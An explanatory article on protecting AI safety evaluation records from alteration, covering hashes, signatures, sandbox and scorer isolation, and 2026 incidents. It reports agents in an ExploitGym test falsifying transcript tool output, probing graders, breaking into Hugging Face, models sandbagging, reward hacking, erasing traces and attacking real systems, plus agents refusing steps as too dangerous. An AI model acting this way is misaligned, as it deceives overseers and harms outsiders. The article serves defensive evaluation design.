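# Tamper-evident evaluation infrastructure: protecting AI safety test results from alteration

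## What an evaluation record contains and who might change it

Tamper-evident evaluation infrastructure is the software, hardware and procedures that make later changes to AI safety test results detectable. A safety test, or evaluation, gives an AI model a set of tasks and measures what it does, such as whether it can break into a computer system or whether it refuses to help someone do so. Before OpenAI releases a model, it runs such tests to measure what the model can do and decide which safeguards it needs. Test scores now shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

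The people who make those decisions rarely watch the test. They rely on the evaluation record, which is everything the tester keeps from the test: the model's identifier, the tasks, the settings, the step-by-step log, the scores and the report. Practices for keeping these records are new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

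### From the model to the published score

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can serve as the example throughout. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart and several research organisations ran Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag. They ran the whole set ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model finds the flag in 212 attempts, or 53%, and that its developer has promised not to release any model that reaches 50% without first adding safeguards.

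The record starts with the model's identifier. A product name can cover several snapshots (saved versions of the model), and companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU and the US, therefore asks evaluators to record both the version and the provider. The model normally stays on the developer's or host's machines, so the record holds only a label. Someone could put the release candidate's label on a weaker snapshot's results without changing any scores, and the developer would then approve the release candidate based on another model's results.

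The record also contains the tasks and the configuration. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, set no limit on the number of flags submitted, and gave the model a Linux container with a command line and Python. The International Network's guidance adds prompt templates, scoring settings and the identifier of the exact code version. Much of this is usually in a code repository. Readers need these details to interpret the score. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI raised the token budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59%. Someone who changed "10 million" to "100 million" in an old record would make a limited test look thorough without changing any scores.

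The harness, the software around the model, then runs the test. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to scan a network, and the harness carries it out and returns the output. The model reads the output and continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The transcript is the log of this exchange. In Inspect, UK AISI's harness, the log file also holds the task, model name, creation time, token counts and each attempt's score. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* documentation, Inspect saves these files by default in a folder named "logs" in the directory where the user started the test. Teams can send them to cloud storage instead, as Dubois and colleagues did. By default, Inspect saves the raw traffic with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that failed.

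An edit to a transcript can matter even when the score does not change. If someone deletes the step in which the model looked up the flag on a website, a shortcut looks like a genuine solution. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. Both are scored as fails, and the difference is visible only in the transcript.

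The scorer turns each attempt into a number. For Cybench it checks the submitted flag; in other tests a second language model acts as judge, so its instructions and verdicts also belong in the log. Turning 13 of the 212 successes into failures would bring the example model down to 199 of 400, or 49.75%, and clear it for release. A single change to the scorer's code could do this across the whole set. Accidental scoring errors give an idea of how much results could shift. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a task set from the research organisation METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

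Software then averages the scores, often saving the result in a separate file. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* gives an example in which a short summary file holds a score of 0.782 over 12,000 questions, with an interval from 0.774 to 0.790, and another file holds the results for each question. If someone edits only the summary, anyone who has the second file can detect the change by recalculating the figures.

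Most outsiders have neither, only the report, which is usually a document on the developer's or evaluator's website. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, asks for the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous task content, attack methods and test questions that later models might train on. There are good reasons to withhold these, but readers then have to take the aggregate result on trust. Quietly removing one sentence from the report, such as a statement that the safeguards were on during the test, can reverse what that result means.

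### Who could alter a record

The parties differ in what they want and in what they can reach.

| Party | Possible motive | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | A passing score | Its test environment and tools, plus any log or scorer those tools can reach |
| Employee | A deadline, a bonus, a grudge, a mistake to hide | Write permission for logs, scoring code or summary files |
| Developer as an institution | An earlier release, a better showing against rivals, less regulation | The model, the storage and the choice of what to publish |
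| Outside evaluator | Future access to models, fees, reputation | Its own logs and report; often only a remote connection to the model |
| Intruder | Sabotage, extortion, advantage for a competitor or a state | Whatever the break-in opens |
| Accident | None | Any program or person that handles the record |

The table includes the tested model because it might try to change its own record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents researched ways to edit their own transcripts during a July 2026 test on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, because they expected the scorer to read those transcripts.

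The developer has the most influence over the record and can distort it without falsifying a file, for example by running a test ten times and publishing the run it likes. It can also influence an outsider's report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. Their report therefore opens with a statement on whether the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which warns readers of possible influence but cannot show whether anyone changed a result.

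*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes two kinds of attacker that a protected test should withstand. A network adversary intercepts, changes or forges messages between the machines involved. A privileged adversary controls the host machine and can copy its memory or roll it back to an earlier state, which would erase anything logged since. An employee with administrator rights has much the same powers without having to break in.

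Accidents are probably the most common cause of a wrong record, although nobody seems to have counted them. Schnabl and colleagues mention staff who mix up audit results or deploy the wrong model version. The International Network warns that a software bug or a changed setting can lead a host to serve a degraded model, which is hard to spot from aggregate results. UK AISI cautions Inspect users that files in Hugging Face's storage buckets, a cloud service Inspect supports, can be changed, so a new run can overwrite an old one.

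### Four properties of a sound record

Integrity means that the record has not changed since it was created. In the example, the record loses its integrity when an employee changes those 13 passes to fails.

Completeness means that nothing is missing. If someone removes 25 successful attempts from a record of 212 successes in 400 attempts, the success rate drops from 53% to 49.9% (187 of 375), even though every remaining line is genuine. Records can also become incomplete by accident. UK AISI's list of bug fixes for Inspect includes a log-reading function that missed some attempts added during a run. The command for rescuing crashed logs, documented in UK AISI's *inspect log*, has an option that leaves the event transcript out of the rescued file.

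Authenticity means that the record's stated author actually produced it. A results file that the developer's marketing team wrote under an outside evaluator's name is not authentic, even if nobody has altered it since.

The fourth property is order in time. Suppose the developer sees the 53% result, writes a policy setting the limit at 55%, and dates the policy a month before the test. The scores are intact, complete and authentic, and the developer releases the model under the backdated policy. Order also matters for preregistration, which means fixing and approving the experiments before the evaluator starts work on the model. Preregistration is worth little if nobody can show that the experiments were fixed and approved first. Inspect puts a timestamp in each log's file name, but anyone who can rename the file can change the timestamp.

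A tamper-evident record can be altered, but alterations are detectable. This suits evaluators better than a tamper-proof record, which nobody could alter, because they have to correct scoring bugs. A tamper-proof record is also hard to promise while an administrator controls the storage. Inspect partly provides tamper evidence. Its score-editing function keeps the original value and adds the new one with an author and a reason. This gives honest colleagues a good audit trail but is weak evidence against a dishonest one, because the author's name is whatever text the editor supplies. The history also sits in the same file as the scores, so a person with write access could rewrite both.

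### Hashes and digital signatures

Stronger protection starts with the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any piece of data. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the fingerprint always has 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a log of several gigabytes. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives an entirely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Schnabl and colleagues' design also requires that nobody should be able to work back from a fingerprint to data that produces it, or to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

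To protect the Cybench log, the evaluator calculates its 64-character hash when the run ends and gives the hash to someone else. A year later, anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and compare the two. If even one pass has been changed to a fail, the hashes will differ. The comparison does not show what changed, and it works only if whoever altered the log could not also replace the stored hash. A hash kept in the same folder as the log therefore detects little beyond accidental changes.

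A hash also does not identify who made the record. A digital signature does this with two linked numbers, a secret key that the signer keeps and a public key that the signer publishes. Signing software combines the secret key with the record's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the record. If the record changes, the check fails, and only someone with the secret key can produce a valid new signature. Schnabl and colleagues built a system in which a special processor signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, so a reader can detect a swapped model as well as a changed score.

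A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed these exact data. The signer could be a thief who stole the key, or an evaluator that changed its own report and signed it again. A signed file also doesn't show whether the evaluator left out unfavorable runs. Checking that records are complete and in chronological order requires a structure that links them to one another, such as the hash chains and Merkle trees used in protected logs.

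### Integrity and validity

All four properties concern the record, while validity is whether the test's score measures what people take it to measure. In the actual Cybench run, Dubois and colleagues found the model's performance unexpectedly low, read some of the transcripts, and saw that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway through. The record was accurate and nobody had altered it, but the score understated what the model could do.

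Contamination instead inflates scores, because the model has seen the answers in training or finds them during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list web-browsing agents that navigated to the benchmark's own dataset. A model may also underperform on purpose, or sandbag. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer incorrectly because good physics results would bring a penalty. Faulty tasks can also distort results. In τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how reliably leading agents could repeat a success. A hash would have matched in all of these cases, so it would not have revealed the problem.

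People find invalid scores by reading records, so integrity matters even for the many current benchmarks where it may be the lesser problem. OpenAI recounts that METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a person that long. Human reviewers then identified successes that came from exploiting shortcuts, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Such a correction depends on complete, unaltered transcripts, so protecting only the headline score would not have been enough.

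The distinction between a flawed test and an altered record is less clear when the model itself interferes. If an agent uses a solution file left in its environment, the test is flawed but the log is still accurate. An agent that rewrites the scoring code to report success, which METR has also observed, corrupts the record during the run. A hash calculated afterward would then protect a false score from later changes, just as it would a true one.

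## Evidence that tested models interfere with their own scores and logs

The best-documented case of models interfering with the record of their own test dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) receives software with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days.

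OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but from July 8 agents left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

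These counts come from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts include the agents' chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Statements about what the agents believed or wanted are based on that text. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of them for twelve kinds of behavior, and they read a selection of what it found.

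### Why the agents tried to deceive the scorer

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks unintentionally have no honest solution, because the target program cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in any of the company's attempts. The share of unsolved tasks should be at least as large as the share of impossible ones, so either the creators' estimate is too high or some agents reached the right answer by another route. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

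Within hours of the board's start, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But their instructions said that a flag counted only if they obtained it through the specified weakness, and they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way.

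They were wrong, because OpenAI had not set up that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out. The investigators did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many false passes the test produced, if any.

The agents mistakenly expected someone to check how they got the answer, so they put their effort into falsifying the evidence. Reading transcripts to catch cheating gives a cheating model a reason to alter them.

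Agents that had already seen the worked-out flag called themselves "poisoned" because their transcripts now showed the flag at a point where they could not have captured it honestly. They needed convincing evidence of a proper break-in and a way to remove the earlier evidence. One agent with a large budget took charge and assigned others to three approaches: replacing the target program, tampering with the grading process, and tampering with transcripts.

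In the first approach, agents built easier versions of many target programs. OpenAI confirmed that the agents placed a substitute in the package store under a trusted name, but found no evidence that any test ran it. If a test had run it, the log would have shown a success on the named task when the agent had solved an easier one.

By July 13, work on the grading process had produced mainly information, and nobody on the board had found a general way around the scorer. Some agents arranged for details about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs ended, and one of these messages revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. These experiments could make an agent fail its own task, so the organizers recruited agents that had little budget left or already considered themselves poisoned.

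The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same search. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer or its source code, and 89 showed interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If most agents were in fact after the scorer, locking away the answer key would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

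### What the agents changed in their transcripts

The agents found ways to make the commands and outputs in their transcripts differ from what had happened on the machine. On the afternoon of July 9, one agent announced that it could add false text to a command's output, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had altered their transcripts. On July 11, agents learned to suppress the real output as well. A few hours later, less than 60 hours after the first message on the main board, they could run one command while the transcript showed another. At least a dozen agents helped develop these methods, and close to a hundred copied them. Several appear to have crashed their own runs while experimenting.

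At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain falsified tool calls. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed cases that Wijk and colleagues already knew about. All the falsified calls they found were small trials and easy to recognize. In one, a command that should have printed the word REAL returned SPOOFTEST instead. They also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many calls to pursue a further goal, and found neither.

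Far more agents were interested in tampering than managed it. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and the investigators think the true share is higher because their search used a narrow definition. Earlier, looser searches gave about 50%, but they also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. More than 15% of the coordinating agent's assignments concerned transcripts. One agent considered writing its own clean log in the hope that the scorer would use it instead of the real one. This would have been an attack on the record's authenticity, since the real log would have stayed unchanged.

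A falsified tool call can change only what comes after it, so agents could not use one to remove the flag from an earlier entry. Agents often edited or deleted log files they could reach in their own environment, but this did not affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a separate mechanism. Most agents recognized this, and one wrote in its reasoning that the file it could change was "Not source of truth". Some agents still deleted entries in case it helped.

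Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed or deleted a past entry in the real transcript, but they could not rule it out for two reasons. First, the agents' environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which removed recent activity from the transcript, and agents tried to trigger these resets. A successful attempt might have erased its own traces, although the agents' repeated failures make success unlikely. Second, agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure between July 13 and July 19, after the period the investigation covered.

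The resets also erased a small amount of activity from most of the transcripts, which the investigators estimate at 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. This accidental loss is larger than any deliberate deletion detected in these records.

The message board was also a poorly protected record. Agents tried to edit or delete messages on it, apparently without success. But some had gained administrator access to the system by the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so its contents could have changed before then. Anyone could also post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, agents started digitally signing important messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. But nothing confirmed who had published a key, and one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without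 checking the signature.

### Two accounts of the same logs

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, August 26, and agreed with much of what the outside investigators found. Both found that agents tried to erase or alter evidence of cheating and discussed this openly in their reasoning. Both also found that the agents were trying to fool automated graders, with little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators reported a successful edit to a past entry.

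OpenAI disagrees with Wijk and colleagues about whether any falsified tool output reached the logs. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents used their technique "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts". OpenAI had supplied those transcripts and attested that they were unredacted.

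Both statements could be true. OpenAI may keep one log for its graders and monitors and produce the transcripts by another route, so the false output could appear in the transcripts but not in the log. OpenAI does not explain in its statement how the log and the transcripts are related. OpenAI may also mean something narrower by "affected". If the false output arrived through the usual channel and the log recorded it accurately, nobody tampered with the log itself, but a grader reading it would still have seen a record of something that never happened. Finally, OpenAI's observations may not have included the cases the outside team found, although OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

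Under the first reading, OpenAI's monitors had an accurate record, while under the second they would have read the same false output as the investigators. Comparing the transcript in which SPOOFTEST appears with the monitors' log of the same call could show which reading is right. OpenAI does not provide this comparison with its statement. Wijk and colleagues were not in a position to request one, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit.

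The part of OpenAI's statement about graders is weak evidence because ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it, had no grader that read transcripts to see how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents had no such grader to mislead. Wijk and colleagues guess that such a grader would have read transcripts like those they received. If they are right, at least 96 of the transcripts it read would have contained false information, though the false entries in July 2026 were only tests.

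### How far the figures can be generalized

OpenAI picked most of the transcripts behind the 7% figure by searching for agents that had used the message board, where the tools for falsifying records were available to everyone. The figure is therefore not the rate at which its agents falsify records in an ordinary test. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all and only these 96 altered anything, the rate would be about 0.5%. Nobody has published a search of the remaining transcripts, so the overall rate is unknown. The 96 cases show that agents could put false entries into a transcript, but the investigators found no evidence that any of those entries changed a result.

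It is harder to say how much the search missed. Wijk and colleagues argue that the crude trials they saw were far from tampering good enough to leave no trace, and that if agents had become that capable, attempts of middling quality should have turned up too. The argument is reasonable for these agents, which celebrated successful tests in their reasoning and shared their methods on the board. Setting up a falsified call also left visible steps in the transcript. The argument would be much weaker for a model that kept its intentions out of its reasoning. These agents didn't try to disguise their intentions, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning, and the investigators are not sure why.

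The outside team's own experience also suggests caution, because an early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The team learned of them only on its third visit, about five weeks after the agents made the first ones. OpenAI's alerts in June and July concerned network traffic, an outage and unusual account activity. After the June 27 alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to stop. The outside team found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking, but none that tried.

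The analysis depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. They caught some errors late, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one write-up, it did not make clear that an agent had deceptively labeled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Such a bias would make the agents look better than they were. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

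It is also unclear whether other tests would produce the same behavior. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Some support for this comes from a test it built afterward, where the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

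But OpenAI's review of the research model's training found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. In another case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time but had no proper way to set it. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and was also rewarded. A model could similarly change any timestamp it can reach in a test record.

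The conditions behind the incident seem less rare than OpenAI's description implies. OpenAI says it is difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended, and the same is true of large benchmarks. It also found that agents were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board the longer they could work, and evaluators use long budgets to measure a model's full ability. The hundredfold reduction comes from product settings that OpenAI had left out of the July tests.

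## Keeping the tested model apart from the scorer and the logs

In the July 2026 ExploitGym test, OpenAI kept the transcripts separate from the log files that agents could edit. This follows the rule that nothing the tested model can control may write or hold the authoritative record, the copy people use to calculate and check the scores.

The rule is hard to follow because an agent needs a lot of access to do its task. In a security test, it needs a computer to work on, software to carry out its commands and a machine to attack. The evaluator then has to judge the result without relying on anything the agent could have changed.

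### The parts and the boundaries between them

A separated design has five parts besides the model. The sandbox is an isolated computer on which the model's commands run. The target system is the machine the model must break into. The tool executor, part of the harness, receives the model's tool calls and sends the commands to the sandbox. The scorer grades the result, and the record store keeps the log.

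| Boundary | What may cross it | Who runs each side |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool executor | Task text and tool output go to the model; replies and tool calls come back | Developer or hosting company; evaluator |
| Tool executor and sandbox | Commands and input files go in; output comes back | Evaluator; in effect the model, once the run starts |
| Sandbox and target | Network traffic both ways, between listed addresses only | In effect the model; evaluator, until the model breaks in |
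| Sandbox and scorer | An answer or a copy of finished files goes to the scorer; nothing comes back | In effect the model; evaluator |
| Executor or scorer and record store | New entries go in; no command to change or delete old ones | Evaluator's test staff; a different administrator |

The evaluator should assume that the model can change anything in the sandbox, and anything on the target once it has broken in. The scorer therefore needs its own copy of the flag, and a log on the target is no better as evidence than one in the sandbox.

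As the July agents showed, the output from the sandbox can also be false, and a separate log does not prevent this. The tool executor can add facts it knows independently, such as the command it sent and the time. For anything else, the evaluator needs observations from outside the sandbox, such as the host machine's record of network traffic.

Scoring a flag is easy because the scorer only compares two short strings. A programming task is harder because the scorer has to run code that the model wrote. The evaluator can copy the finished files into a fresh container with clean tests, but the model's code could still interfere with the tests when it runs there. Keeping the expected answers and the final comparison outside that container is safer. If the scorer is a language model that reads the transcript, isolation cannot stop the transcript from containing text meant to influence the grade.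 The evaluator can at least give the scorer no tools and let it return only a grade.

The API key for calling the model should also stay outside the sandbox. An agent that had the key could call the model directly, and those calls would not appear in the transcript.

### What Inspect separates and what it leaves to the operator

Inspect separates the model's commands from the program that writes the log. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation describes the defaults for Docker, a widely used program for running containers. Each attempt gets its own container with no network access, and Inspect blocks settings that would let a container write to folders on the host machine, because a model with that access could rewrite the configuration file and give later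 attempts more privileges.

Inspect still leaves much of this separation to the operator. The code for tools, agents and scorers runs in Inspect's main process on the host, and only the work that this code explicitly sends to the sandbox runs in the container. If a tool runs the model's Python code directly, that code runs on the host alongside the program that writes the log. Inspect also has a "local" option that uses the same file system as the evaluation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* page restricts this option to evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. The outer sandbox protects the host, but the agent and the log files are still together inside it.

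A scorer can also run commands in the sandbox. Those commands run in the default container, which is normally where the agent worked, unless the scorer's author names another one. To separate the scorer from the agent, the operator has to define a second container or do the comparison in the main process.

A task's author can easily open network access by mistake. Inspect's default container configuration turns the network off, but if the author supplies their own, perhaps only to set a memory limit, it replaces Inspect's. Docker then allows outgoing internet connections unless the author's configuration also turns the network off.

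When a command produces more than 10 MB of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the end and still report success, so the transcript can lack the beginning. Docker builds each container from a template called an image, and an image's label can point to different software after its publisher releases an update. An evaluator who wants to show which software the model worked with should therefore select and log the image by its hash.

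UK AISI also acknowledges that a future agent might send output designed to attack Inspect's own code. If the attack succeeded, the agent would gain access to the program that writes the log. Sending each log entry to another machine as soon as it is written would protect the entries made before the attack, provided Inspect had no permission to delete them there.

METR's platform Hawk, which runs Inspect tests in the cloud, closes several of these gaps. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted process that makes all calls to the model and an untrusted sandbox that never receives a key. By default, a sandbox can reach only the DNS service and the other containers for the same attempt. An operator can isolate a container that holds hidden tests from these too, and the harness can still reach it through the cluster's control system.

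Hawk also has a "strict" level, at which it refuses to start a test if a required protection is missing. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, strict is the default only if the operator has made it so. At the ordinary level, most sandboxes share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and an agent that took over the kernel would control everything on that machine. This is a good reason to keep the record store on a different machine, even when the containers look well separated.

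### Benchmarks that the agent can score for itself

Many popular benchmarks lack this separation. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that Hao Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley built to exploit the software around a test. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on five agent benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

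The researchers blame a systemic failure of isolation more than individual bugs in scoring code. In the basic case, the agent works in a container, and when it finishes, the harness runs the scoring program in that same container and reads the result. By then, the agent may have been able to change the test files, the software that runs them, or the place where the result appears. The harness logs the score it reads, even if the agent has altered it.

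Some benchmarks protect individual files. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, notes in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified typically restore the original tests before scoring. CAISI also suggests adding checks the agent does not know about. Both measures make cheating harder, but restoring the tests does not restore the other software the scorer depends on. Moving the scorer out of the agent's environment protects both the tests and that software.

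The Berkeley agent was looking for these faults, so its scores show what the benchmarks allow, not how often ordinary models cheat. For ordinary models, Buntz cites METR's 2025 finding that older models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited the scoring in up to 100% of attempts on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. He also mentions that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, unable to solve a task directly, found an exploit that gave it extra permissions and then erased its own traces. Inspecting the sandbox after such a run might reveal nothing, so the evaluator would need a log kept outside it.

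### How shared services and wrong settings defeat isolation

A sandbox without internet access often still needs resources from outside. CAISI found that agents in its tests used the internet mostly to install software packages, which gives evaluators a reason to keep a package server within reach. That server connects the sandbox to the rest of the network. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that the models in the ExploitGym incident escaped through an unknown weakness in such a server.

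CAISI now runs programming tests entirely offline and limits network access in cybersecurity tests to package installation and a list of approved sites. At the strict level, Hawk can send traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that allows downloads from named sites but blocks most uploads. METR warns that even a download request can carry data out in the web address. Tools such as web search and code execution can also run on the model provider's own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises treating access to these tools as network access.

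Runs can also influence each other through the public internet. In July 2026, UK AISI gave models internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. The tests of the two companies' models were therefore no longer independent, although each agent had its own environment.

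A wrong setting can have the same effect without a break-in. After OpenAI disclosed the ExploitGym incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents over six runs, about one run in 23,500. In all three, the prompt said Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online. The security company Irregular had built the environments, and neither it nor Anthropic knew about the error.

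In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The count of three was too low. While collecting files for METR, Anthropic staff found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for public network addresses and similar signs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no further incident of similar severity.

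Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports attacks on outsiders in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Interpreting the scores also requires knowing how many runs had internet access. If a model looked up a solution online without attacking anyone, Irregular's figure would not include that run, even though its score would be wrong.

The companies' accounts also differ on the extent of the problem. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular may be referring only to the case with the matching company name, which is the focus of its account. The Record reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. Models from Meta and OpenAI were also involved. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access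 for the models it tests.

### Recording the network access a run really had

The prompts in these runs falsely stated that the model had no internet access, so anyone who later read only the transcript might have taken the attacks for part of a simulation. Monitoring software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

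The evaluation record should therefore contain both the network policy actually in force and the one stated in the task file or prompt. Before the model starts, the harness can try to connect from inside the sandbox to a public website, neighboring containers and the record store, then log the results and the rules that the network software has loaded. If the harness reaches the website when the task file specifies "no network", it should stop the run. With this entry in every record, Anthropic could have filtered for the affected runs and would have had much less need to search the transcripts.

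*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own interface. Anthropic also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no access. That instruction remains accurate in the record even if the network is misconfigured.

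Declared settings can be misleading on carefully built platforms too. On some Hawk installations, "strict" normally gives each container its own small virtual machine, but a sandbox with a storage volume runs under gVisor, a different isolation system. Hawk logs the reason, but someone who sees only "strict" in a report can't tell which system the run used. The list of permitted sites for a strict test also replaces the task's own list, and Hawk drops any site missing from the replacement without raising an error. Two evaluators could therefore run the same task file and give the model access to different sites.

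CAISI had a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified. It had been running the benchmark with internet access while other evaluators had not, which it discovered by reading their published transcripts. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use.

A connection test at the start of a run can find only the open routes it checks, and the network can change during the run. Such a test would not have exposed the unknown weakness in OpenAI's package server. The evaluator therefore also needs a continuous log of connections, which a machine outside the sandbox should keep. UK AISI discovered its July incident this way, when monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began. Hawk's proxy can also log requests, but Hawk bypasses the proxy and keeps no request log in most configurations that give a sandbox access to the whole internet.

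### Who should host the test

Technical separation keeps the model away from the record, but whoever administers the machines can still change the record. The choice of host determines who those administrators are. The comparison below is based on who controls each machine, because the incidents of 2026 are too few to show which arrangement works best.

| Host | Record integrity | Security of the model's weights | Cost | Remaining trust |
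|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak against the developer, which controls every part | Strong; the weights stay in place | Lowest | The developer's honesty and internal controls |
| Outside evaluator, with a remote connection to the model | Stronger; the developer cannot edit the evaluator's log | Strong; only text crosses | Higher; the evaluator needs its own platform | The developer serves the right model; the evaluator is honest and competent |
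| Neutral cloud, with the model on it | Potentially strongest, if neither party can change the store alone | Weaker; the weights leave the developer's machines | Probably highest | The cloud operator and the setup both parties agreed |

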